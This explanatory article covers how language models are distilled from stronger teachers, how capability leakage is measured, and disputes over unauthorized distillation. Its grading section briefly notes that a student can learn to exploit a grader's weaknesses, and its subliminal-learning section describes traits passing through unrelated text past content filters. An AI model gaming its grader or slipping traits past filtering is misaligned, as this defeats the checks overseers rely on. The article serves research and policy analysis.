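# Whether AI models that teach other models leak frontier capabilities, and how that could be governed

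## How one AI model teaches another, and what would count as a leak

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small, cheap models that behave like large, expensive ones. Since early 2025, American AI companies that sell online access to their strongest models have accused Chinese competitors of training on those models' output. Much of the dispute depends on how much of a frontier capability (an ability that only the strongest current models have) a competitor can pick up from a model's answers alone, which neither side has settled.

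### Weights, training and access

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It calculates the probabilities using billions of fixed numbers called weights; "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion of them. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, usually in stages.

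Pretraining is the stage that uses the most text. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of documents, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned many facts and patterns but often fails to do what a user asks. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses.

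Reinforcement learning works differently, because the developer supplies no answer to copy. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained an experimental model this way straight from a base model, with sixteen attempts at each question and a reward for correct final answers in the right format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That stage used no worked examples from people or from other models, which matters later on: there is a road to strong reasoning that does not pass through a teacher. (The finished R1 model went through a longer sequence, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in alternation.)

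A company can let outsiders use a model by selling access through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers while the model stays on the company's servers. Customers can ask any question but cannot see the training data, the model's design or its next-token probabilities, according to Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The company can instead publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. People had downloaded R1, one such open-weight model, 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

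### One question, one answer, one training pair

Suppose a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, how far Jack has driven in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The teacher writes out that a year has three four-month periods, that 37,000 times 3 is 111,000 miles a year, and that nine such years make 999,000 miles. The step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer is called a trace, and the developer stores it with the question as a training pair. The arithmetic here comes from a trace that *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) prints as an example of useful training material.

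The student then goes through the teacher's working one token at a time. At each point it has the question and the working so far, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | question, answer so far) over all the tokens of the answer. So when the working reaches "37,000 times", training makes "3" more probable in a context where three four-month periods have just come up. A pair whose answer was only the number 999,000 would not teach the student these steps. One pair barely changes the weights, so developers collect thousands or millions of them.

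### An ordinary practice

Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The post calls the method legitimate, even though it accuses three Chinese companies of abusing it. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned compact models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's reasoning traces and publicly released the results.

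By 2026, developers were also using distillation with teachers no larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that several developers now train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains from the same base model, then distil them into one general student of the same size. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. A "stronger" teacher therefore only has to be stronger at the skill being taught, and can otherwise match the student.

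Companies also commonly distill from other companies' models, though it is less clear what is permitted. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes that his own group's Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed teachers, and that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. He also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Providers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from the output, but Lambert finds that providers have seldom enforced this. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google, OpenAI and Amazon sell distillation as a service, so OpenAI permits the technique but forbids using it to compete with OpenAI.

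### From handwritten digits to DeepSeek

Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed the knowledge of many models into one when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea into what they called distillation. They trained a "student" model on all the probabilities a "teacher" model assigned, because even those for wrong answers carry information: a teacher may give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of showing a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of showing a carrot. In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600 in all. In a blind comparison, their student won 90 times and its teacher 89. Two months later Gudibande and colleagues cast doubt on such results. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their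 students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the students had gained little or nothing on tests of knowledge and coding, except on a narrow task for which the researchers had collected matching examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at what DeepSeek described as a fraction of the cost. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025), and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". OpenAI declined to give details when asked by Nolan (2025) for *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

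The meaning of "distillation" has broadened since 2015. In the strict sense used then, a student needs the teacher's internal probabilities, so, as Quanta Magazine points out, an outsider cannot secretly distil a closed model. An outsider can only ask it questions and train on the replies. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the broader current usage, which includes training on those replies, training on reasoning traces where a provider shows them, and even using a strong model to judge a weaker one's attempts. Companies and officials now argue about distillation in this broader sense.

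### What would count as a leak

A student that trains on a teacher's answers will usually get better at something. That alone does not show that anything leaked, since it might have got better by training on something else. Leakage is a counterfactual quantity: what the student can do, minus what it could have done from other data with the same effort. On any given test,

leakage = taught student's score − untaught student's score

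gap recovered = leakage ÷ (teacher's score − untaught student's score)

The speech-recognition experiment in Hinton and colleagues is about as clean a case as one could ask for. Ten models together, acting as the teacher, classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly. A single model of the same design that trained on the same recordings without a teacher managed 58.9%, and a distilled one managed 60.8%. Leakage is 1.9 points and the gap recovered is about 86%. (The whole gap was only 2.2 points, so a high share can still be a small gain.)

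Their better-known result, on handwritten digits, shows how a weak baseline can make a leak look bigger than it is. A large network made 67 errors on the test, a smaller one made 146, and the smaller one made 74 when the large one taught it, which appeared to close 91% of the gap. But the researchers had trained the large network with two standard protections against memorising the training set and with slightly shifted copies of the images, and had used none of these on the untaught small network. Those measures might have removed some of the 72 errors that separated the untaught network from the taught one, without any teacher.

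The baseline is even harder to establish for commercial language models. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about encyclopaedic facts, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. They compared the student with the same model before fine-tuning. Human-written questions and answers of the same kind might have produced part of the gain, so the improvement is best read as an upper limit on the leakage.

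A comparison at "the same effort" should also account for the computing power needed to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary pretraining at equal computing budgets. If a teacher already exists, distillation works better up to a certain budget, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is the better use of computing power. A company that trains on a competitor's model is in the first position, because the competitor has already trained the teacher. The result concerns pretraining and carries over only loosely to fine-tuning on answers bought through an API, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of computing power has less to gain from a teacher than one with little.

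A leak can also be measured by how much time and money the teacher saves the student in reaching a given level of ability. Anthropic makes its complaint in these terms, saying that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. This is often the more natural measure. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who refereed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggest its method did not need them. If he is right, any copying would mostly have saved DeepSeek time.

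The closed model's contribution also depends on what counts as "other data". If a freely downloadable model could have written equally good training pairs, that contribution is small, however many of the closed model's answers the student's developer used. This is plausible, since Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model, and that open projects have struggled to make use of the strongest models.

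A purely untaught student may no longer exist. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek says it pretrained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (training examples written by a model), but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anyone who pretrains on recent web pages will train on some of this text too. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert gives a harder case. A developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the program on many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT. Under the counterfactual definition, the question is how much worse the model would be if some other converter had prepared the documents, and the answer here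 is probably "hardly at all". But the developer of a large commercial model would have to build it twice to measure the difference exactly.

### Whether it moved, whether anyone allowed it, whether it does harm

People who say that a company "stole" a model's capabilities tend to claim at once that an ability passed from the teacher to the student, that the teacher's owner had not agreed to it, and that the world is worse off because the student now has it. Often only some of these claims are true.

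DeepSeek transferred ability from its own teacher model to its small models. Whether it is dangerous that anyone can download them is a separate question, and no provider's terms of use bear on it. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic use because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. They also considered misuse, and judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. If a company opened thousands of false accounts and collected millions of answers but got very little out of them, it would plainly breach the provider's terms with hardly any leakage.

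Some definitions include the lack of permission in the term itself. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which argues for government intervention, distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. By that test, an attempt that fails or does no harm is still an attack. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) likewise recognises distillation as a legitimate technique while calling the conduct of six Chinese firms malicious. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions for the fraud but not for the technique. Lambert would replace "distillation attack" with "jailbreaking or abuse", for fear that the term will make a standard research method sound like a crime. "Unauthorized"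 is a plainer word for distillation that breaks the provider's terms or uses deception to get access, and it implies nothing about how much capability leaks or how dangerous the leak is.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled copies of its models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The argument has some merit, because a provider can set conditions for a partner but not for a customer using a false name. But whether a student model refuses dangerous requests depends on whether its developer trains it to refuse them, and even a developer with full permission can skip that training.

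Better checks on who opens an account can help prevent distillation without permission, but they do little to reduce danger if the same ability is already available elsewhere. Sokhansanj therefore wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models would give the same help. This is the same calculation as for leakage, but it measures the capacity to do harm instead of a test score, and the result again depends mostly on the baseline.

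## Ways a stronger model's output trains a weaker one

The teaching methods below differ mostly in what the student's developer needs from the teacher. Some require only the teacher's text, which any customer can get. Others require its token probabilities, which anyone who has the weights can compute, even for text the teacher didn't write.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The original method of Hinton and colleagues uses the probabilities. A network first computes a raw score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores:

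p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher T flattens the probabilities, so that the unlikely answers become large enough to affect training.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured milk into her" and only three next words are possible. The teacher scores "coffee" 6, "tea" 3 and "shoe" 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

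Suppose two students both give "coffee" 70% at T = 3, but the first gives "tea" 20% and "shoe" 10%, while the second gives "tea" 10% and "shoe" 20%. If training uses only the fact that "coffee" was right, both students get the same loss, and training pushes "tea" and "shoe" down in both. If training instead uses the teacher's softened probabilities, p_i, the loss is −Σ p_i log q_i, where q_i is the student's probability. The loss is then 0.84 for the first student and 0.95 for the second. Training now raises "tea" and lowers "shoe" in the second student, so it learns that "tea" is a more sensible wrong answer than "shoe".

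Where the right answer is known, Hinton and colleagues add it as a second term:

loss = w · T² · (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − w) · (−log q_correct)

The first term uses temperature T for both models, and the second uses the student's ordinary probabilities at T = 1. The weight w sets how much the teacher counts. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that the best results generally came from putting much less weight on the right answers than on the teacher. The first term is multiplied by T² because the adjustments it produces shrink as 1/T². Without that factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

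Soft labels can even teach a student about a category that is missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test correctly, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected a single number that had made it too unlikely to answer "3". Its only information about 3s came from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when labeling other digits, such as 2s, 5s and 8s.

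A language model can learn from its teacher's probabilities at every token. The vocabulary is large (50,304 tokens in Pythia, a family of small open models), so developers often keep only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. The teacher and student also need to split text into tokens in much the same way, or their probabilities do not line up. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired models from different families and could compare only the tokens in both vocabularies.

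### Training on what the teacher writes

Text carries the same information as the teacher's probabilities, but each sample reveals less of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from a company that sells tools for training models, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so training on either has the same objective. But that estimate can be very noisy. In the milk example, someone who could only read the teacher's completions would see "tea" about once in 21 tries and "shoe" about once in 425. Developers usually ask hundreds of thousands of different questions, rather than one question hundreds of times, and rely on the student to learn what the answers have in common.

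Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output works quite well for reasoning, because a long trace supplies a training target at every token. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 400,000 problems, using traces from a larger open reasoning model. The fine-tuned model reached 60% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The first gains took relatively few problems, but the company estimated that ten more points would take about two million.

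The student also practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has seen no example of how to recover, and its errors compound, most of all on long tasks. The post compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach.

All of this needs only text, though the provider decides how much text to show. Allouah and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already limit how much of their models' reasoning customers see, for instance by showing a summary. The students that Allouah and colleagues trained on such summaries still improved somewhat. A teacher can also write a derivation after it has answered. Anthropic says that accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked its model, Claude, to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. That derivation may differ from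 how Claude reached the answer, but it is useful for training as long as it is a good way to reach that answer.

### Turning answers into a training set

Developers rarely train a student model on all of its teacher's output. In a typical synthetic-data pipeline, they choose prompts, generate answers with the teacher, remove wrong answers and duplicates, and train the student on the rest.

The prompts largely determine what the student learns. *ReAD* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts by filling in templates for eight abilities, including mathematics, coding and tool use. It scores each prompt's difficulty by features such as the number of reasoning steps, gives the student more hard prompts as training goes on, and limits each template's share so that no single pattern dominates.

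The teacher can also write the tasks that the student trains on. According to Anthropic, some of the prompts it detected were used to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that a round of reinforcement learning requires. In that case, the student trains on its own attempts at those tasks and may never receive an answer from the teacher.

Next the developer asks the teacher for one or more answers to each prompt and filters them. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in coding it can run tests. Some faulty traces still get through, because bad working can lead to a right answer. The filter can make the training set more accurate than the teacher. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of hard problems and the developer keeps only those solutions, every final answer in the training set is correct. Part of the student's gain then comes from the checking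 program, so counting all of it as leakage would be a mistake. A fairer baseline is a student trained on its own answers after the same filter.

When a program can't check the stronger model's output, people or models have to judge it. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from 2,000 short dialogues, including one with someone whose takeaway bag had split and dropped tacos on the ground. Each dialogue had one reply from a person and one from each of four large models, and human raters had scored every reply from 1 to 3. If the human reply and the model's reply both got the top score, both went into the fine-tuning set. If only the model's reply did, the two became a contrasting pair for a second round of training.

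Duplicate solutions harm training because each copy pushes the student further towards the same wording. Duplicates that appear in both the training data and the test also inflate the student's score.

Adding more data of one kind eventually helps less. Cheng and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to teach an 8-billion-parameter one a single ability at a time. For the abilities that improved most, going from 20 to 80 million tokens helped more than going from 80 to 150 million, and the damage to the student's other abilities grew as tokens were added. So if we know only that a developer collected billions of tokens, we can't estimate the gain by multiplying up from smaller amounts.

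### The teacher as grader

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and no simple program can score an essay or a piece of legal advice. A strong model can, by grading each of the student's attempts against a rubric, or list of criteria. Alternatively, the strong model picks the better of two attempts, and training raises the student's probability of writing that one relative to the other. Both methods need only ordinary text access to the strong model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading.

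A grade conveys little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and does not show where the attempt went wrong. A grader that adds comments is explaining as well as grading. The student also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. The student can also learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, for example by writing in whatever style earns high marks.

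Unlike a copied answer, a grade from the teacher model applies to the student model's own output. The teacher's grades can also be useful on tasks where its own answers are unremarkable.

A provider would find it hard to tell grading from innocent use. Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini judge whether their finished student gave better replies than the untaught model. They used the verdicts for evaluation, not training, but the requests would have looked much the same in either case.

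### A mark for every token

On-policy distillation combines the two ideas: the student writes, and the teacher scores every token. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training.) For each token the reward is

log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

where both models see the same question and the same text so far. If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher would have given it 3%, the reward is log(0.03 ÷ 0.60), or about −3.0. If the student gave 50% and the teacher 80%, it is about +0.5. Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this reward is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It reaches zero when the two models behave identically.

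Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

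On-policy distillation takes little compute because the teacher only processes text instead of generating it. The company cites figures from the Qwen3 team, which compared two ways of improving a fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 processor hours and reached 67.6% on the 2024 mathematics competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher.

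On-policy distillation does not work with every teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved and trained it with a teacher that was almost five times its size and scored slightly higher. The student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. The teacher came from the same family as the original student model and had learned nothing beyond what that family already knew, so imitating it undid the improvement. In another pair of runs, two teachers with similar scores gave clearly different results, and the student did better with the teacher whose likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. The researchers rescued some failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers. They also found that the teacher's scores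 for the student's output become less reliable further into a long answer, which makes long tasks harder to teach this way.

On-policy distillation can only improve what the student already writes occasionally, so it is poor at teaching new facts and good at sharpening or restoring a skill. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on the company's internal documents, the model's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the model's earlier version as the teacher, raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

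Whether on-policy distillation can leak a teacher's capabilities depends mainly on the access it requires. The student's developer must be able to submit any text to the teacher and get back the probability of each token in it. An API that returns probabilities only for text the teacher generated is not enough. Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher, and Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.AI have all used on-policy distillation in building their models. A provider that returns only text prevents outsiders from using this method on its models, leaving them with the cruder marks described above.

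### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names the cat more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

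In Cloud's experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Cloud's, reports that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A plausible reason is that two copies of one model share internal quirks. A teacher's preference for cats slightly shifts which numbers it writes, and the easiest way for an identical copy to reproduce that shift is to move its weights in the same direction, which also gives it the preference. A model with different weights can fit the numbers in some other way, without acquiring the preference.

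Skills, which bear more directly on frontier capabilities than animal preferences do, can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday requests that had nothing to do with counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time. A control student, trained on the untaught base model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%, and the teacher scored 97.6%. The teacher's counting training therefore accounts for 17.5 points of the student's score, about a quarter of the gap between the control and the teacher. When the researchers changed which parts of both models they trained, the student reached 59.8%.

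A harder skill transferred only in part, and only when the student trained on the teacher's token probabilities. The task was to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no earlier training text could have contained. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, in unrelated text, explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the sampled text alone learned only the format of the answers.

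Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its replies when the test opened with the same standing instruction as the training examples, and in 13% when the instruction was missing. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a very small Pythia model, so the effect cannot be purely a product of LoRA.

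Tang and colleagues also found that transfer does not require a shared base model, though sharing one helps a great deal when the student trains on sampled numbers. When Pythia teachers and students were built from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia models and the differently designed OLMo models, 14% of students did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen chat models. The advantage of a shared base mostly disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In those experiments, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

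A filter that screens training text for forbidden content can therefore miss a trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested this with eight new kinds of training task. The researchers removed references to the trait, a preference, with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1 as a judge, but it still transferred in all eight. A developer who distils between models with a common ancestor should so track which model generated the data and what that model had been trained to do, as well as what the data contains. This applies to a company that merges its own specialist models and to the many developers who build on the same open-weight model.

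When a company trains its own base model on text from a foreign closed model, hidden transfer is unlikely to add much, because the two models share no common ancestor and the company usually cannot see the teacher's output probabilities. Most of what the student learns will be visible in the text, so a provider that withholds answers on a dangerous subject still withholds most of what the student could learn about it from the teacher.

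### Access and visibility compared

The last column of the table applies only to a teacher behind an API. If the developer has downloaded the teacher's weights, the provider sees nothing in any of these cases. Each request pattern also has legitimate uses, so the patterns are only clues. Anthropic considers it telling when many coordinated accounts send huge numbers of the same narrow kind of request.

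| Channel | Access required | What it carries best | What a provider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for all tokens, or the most likely few, at each position | The teacher's finer distinctions, including which mistakes are nearly right | Bulk requests for probabilities, if the API offers them |
| Fine-tuning on answers and traces | Text; visible reasoning helps | Methods, formats and step-by-step working | Large volumes of similar prompts, often with requests to show the working |
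| Synthetic-data pipeline | Text, plus a way to check answers | Skills with checkable results, such as mathematics and coding | Templated prompts, repeated attempts at one problem, requests for new tasks |
| Grading | Text | Judgements of quality where no program can check | Rubrics and other models' attempts going in, short marks or choices coming out |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text that the student wrote | Sharpening or restoring skills the student partly has | Bulk scoring of outside text, if the API allows it |
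| Subliminal learning | Text if both models share a base; otherwise usually probabilities | Preferences and habits, and some narrow skills in part | Nothing unusual in the content of the text |

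## Measuring how much capability a student gains

Measuring the capability gained requires a training experiment, even if we know how the developer taught the student. The hardest part is deciding what to compare the taught student with.

### Four scores and a ratio

An evaluator chooses a task that the teacher does well and the student does badly, keeps the test problems out of the training data, and collects four scores under the same conditions:

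- the teacher's score
- the untaught student's score, before any extra training
- the score of a control student, which trains on a similar amount of material about the same subject without the teacher's help
- the taught student's score

The gap recovered is the same ratio as before, except that the control takes the place of the untaught student:

gap recovered = (taught − control) ÷ (teacher − control)

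Suppose the teacher scores 80, the untaught student 20, the control student 40 and the taught student 60. Teaching closed two-thirds of the gap between the untaught student's score and the teacher's, but only half of the gap between the control's score and the teacher's, because 20 of the taught student's 40-point gain came from practice it could have had without the teacher. The untaught score is still useful for checking the control. If the control student scores below it, the control's training did damage, and almost any teacher would seem effective by comparison.

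The ratio can mislead when the gap between teacher and control is small. If the teacher scores 62 and the control 60, a one-point error in the taught student's score changes the ratio by 50 percentage points. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which uses the untuned base model as its baseline, therefore reports the gain in points beside every ratio. Its student recovered between 12% and 92% of the gap, depending on which quality of a summary the test scored. The ratio can also exceed 100%, because a student can outscore its teacher on a particular test.

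### Frontier traces on two sets of mathematics problems

Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They trained a control student on only the questions and final answers, without the intermediate steps. They averaged the scores over three training runs.

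| Student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Control, questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Taught with Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Taught with Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Taught with GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The formula also requires the teachers' scores. For illustration, this calculation assumes that each teacher would score 95% on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. On GSM8K, the gap recovered with the GPT traces is (54.78 − 3.43) ÷ (95 − 3.43), or 56%, and the figures for the other two teachers are 53% and 55%. On MATH, the figures are 1% for Gemini, 5% for GPT and 6% for Claude. The assumed scores hardly affect the conclusion. If the GPT model scored 90% on GSM8K instead, its figure would rise only to 59%.

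The choice of control matters much more. Using the untaught student as the baseline raises Gemini's share of the MATH gap from 1% to 12%, and Claude's from 6% to 17%. Most of that apparent leak came from practising on questions and answers, which the student could have done without any of these teachers.

The question-and-answer control is rather weak on GSM8K. A student trained only on bare answers isn't trained to write out its working, which probably explains its score of 3.43% on these school arithmetic problems. Both datasets include worked solutions written by people, and a student trained on those would have been a stronger control.

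Another possible control is a student trained on a freely available model. In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained the same Llama model on traces from a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model. They measured that teacher at 87.22% on GSM8K and 61.78% on MATH, so the gap recovered can be calculated without assuming the teacher's scores. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15.17% on MATH, recovering 64% and 8% of the gap between the question-and-answer control and the teacher. It did better on GSM8K than any student of the commercial models, and better on MATH than two of the three. If the training recipes were otherwise the same, training on the commercial models' traces gave no gain over the open-weight model's traces on GSM8K, and at most 1.2 points on MATH.

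So the same student can show a large leak, a small one or none, depending on what it is compared with. The question-and-answer control is reasonable for testing whether written working teaches more than answers do. A government deciding whether to restrict access to closed models should instead compare the student with one taught by the free teacher, because developers without access would use that teacher. The free teacher was itself a student of DeepSeek's R1, so its traces carry some of R1's ability. Neither test measures a frontier capability, because a 7-billion-parameter model already solves most of GSM8K.

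### A teacher against practice

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that students copied ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities. Those students learned mostly from short replies to a broad mix of requests, and a confident tone easily impressed the human raters. By 2025, developers were training stronger base models on long reasoning traces for problems with checkable answers, and scoring them by whether the answers were right. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on R1's traces. The distilled model scored 50.4% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 10% for the ordinary one, and 49% compared with 30.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also beat an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model on both tests, which better imitation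 of style can't explain.

Those comparisons have no control student, so they give an upper limit on how much the student gained from the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a demanding control. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and trained another copy without a teacher, using a long run of reinforcement learning. On the 2024 mathematics competition, the taught student scored 72.6%, the control 47.0% and R1 79.8%, so teaching closed 78% of the gap between the control and R1. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 62.1%, 55.0% and 71.5%, so teaching closed 43% of the gap.

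This is good evidence that a teacher can improve a mid-sized model more than reinforcement learning alone. It is less informative about a developer with a much larger model, because DeepSeek's own base model, many times the size of the Qwen model, beat this student on the same competition after only reinforcement learning.

A rise in score can also come from ability that the base model already had but seldom used. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. At 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about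 9% more of one mathematics test than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the working for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues conclude that the student had learned reasoning patterns the base model lacked. But it was trained on far more material than the reinforcement-learning models, so the experiment is stronger evidence that distillation can add capabilities than that reinforcement learning can't. The experiment also tested only reinforcement-learning methods that researchers were using in early 2025.

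The same check is useful in any leakage study. If the control student solves a problem once in 200 tries and the taught student solves it every time, the teacher mainly made an existing skill reliable. That is still valuable to a developer, but the developer could probably have achieved the same improvement by sampling many answers and training on the correct ones. A large gain from a very small training set also suggests that the student already had most of the skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much better at competition mathematics by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. A thousand examples can hardly contain that much mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from the base model.

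Claims about savings in computing power also need a control. Wani and colleagues estimate that making a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes about 2,000 times less computation than training an ordinary one. Their figure for the distilled model includes the teacher's generation of text and the student's fine-tuning. It excludes all of the teacher's training and the pretraining of the student, which was fine-tuned from that same ordinary model. A developer who starts with a free base model does save this much, but most of the saving comes from the pretraining that the base model's publisher has already done.

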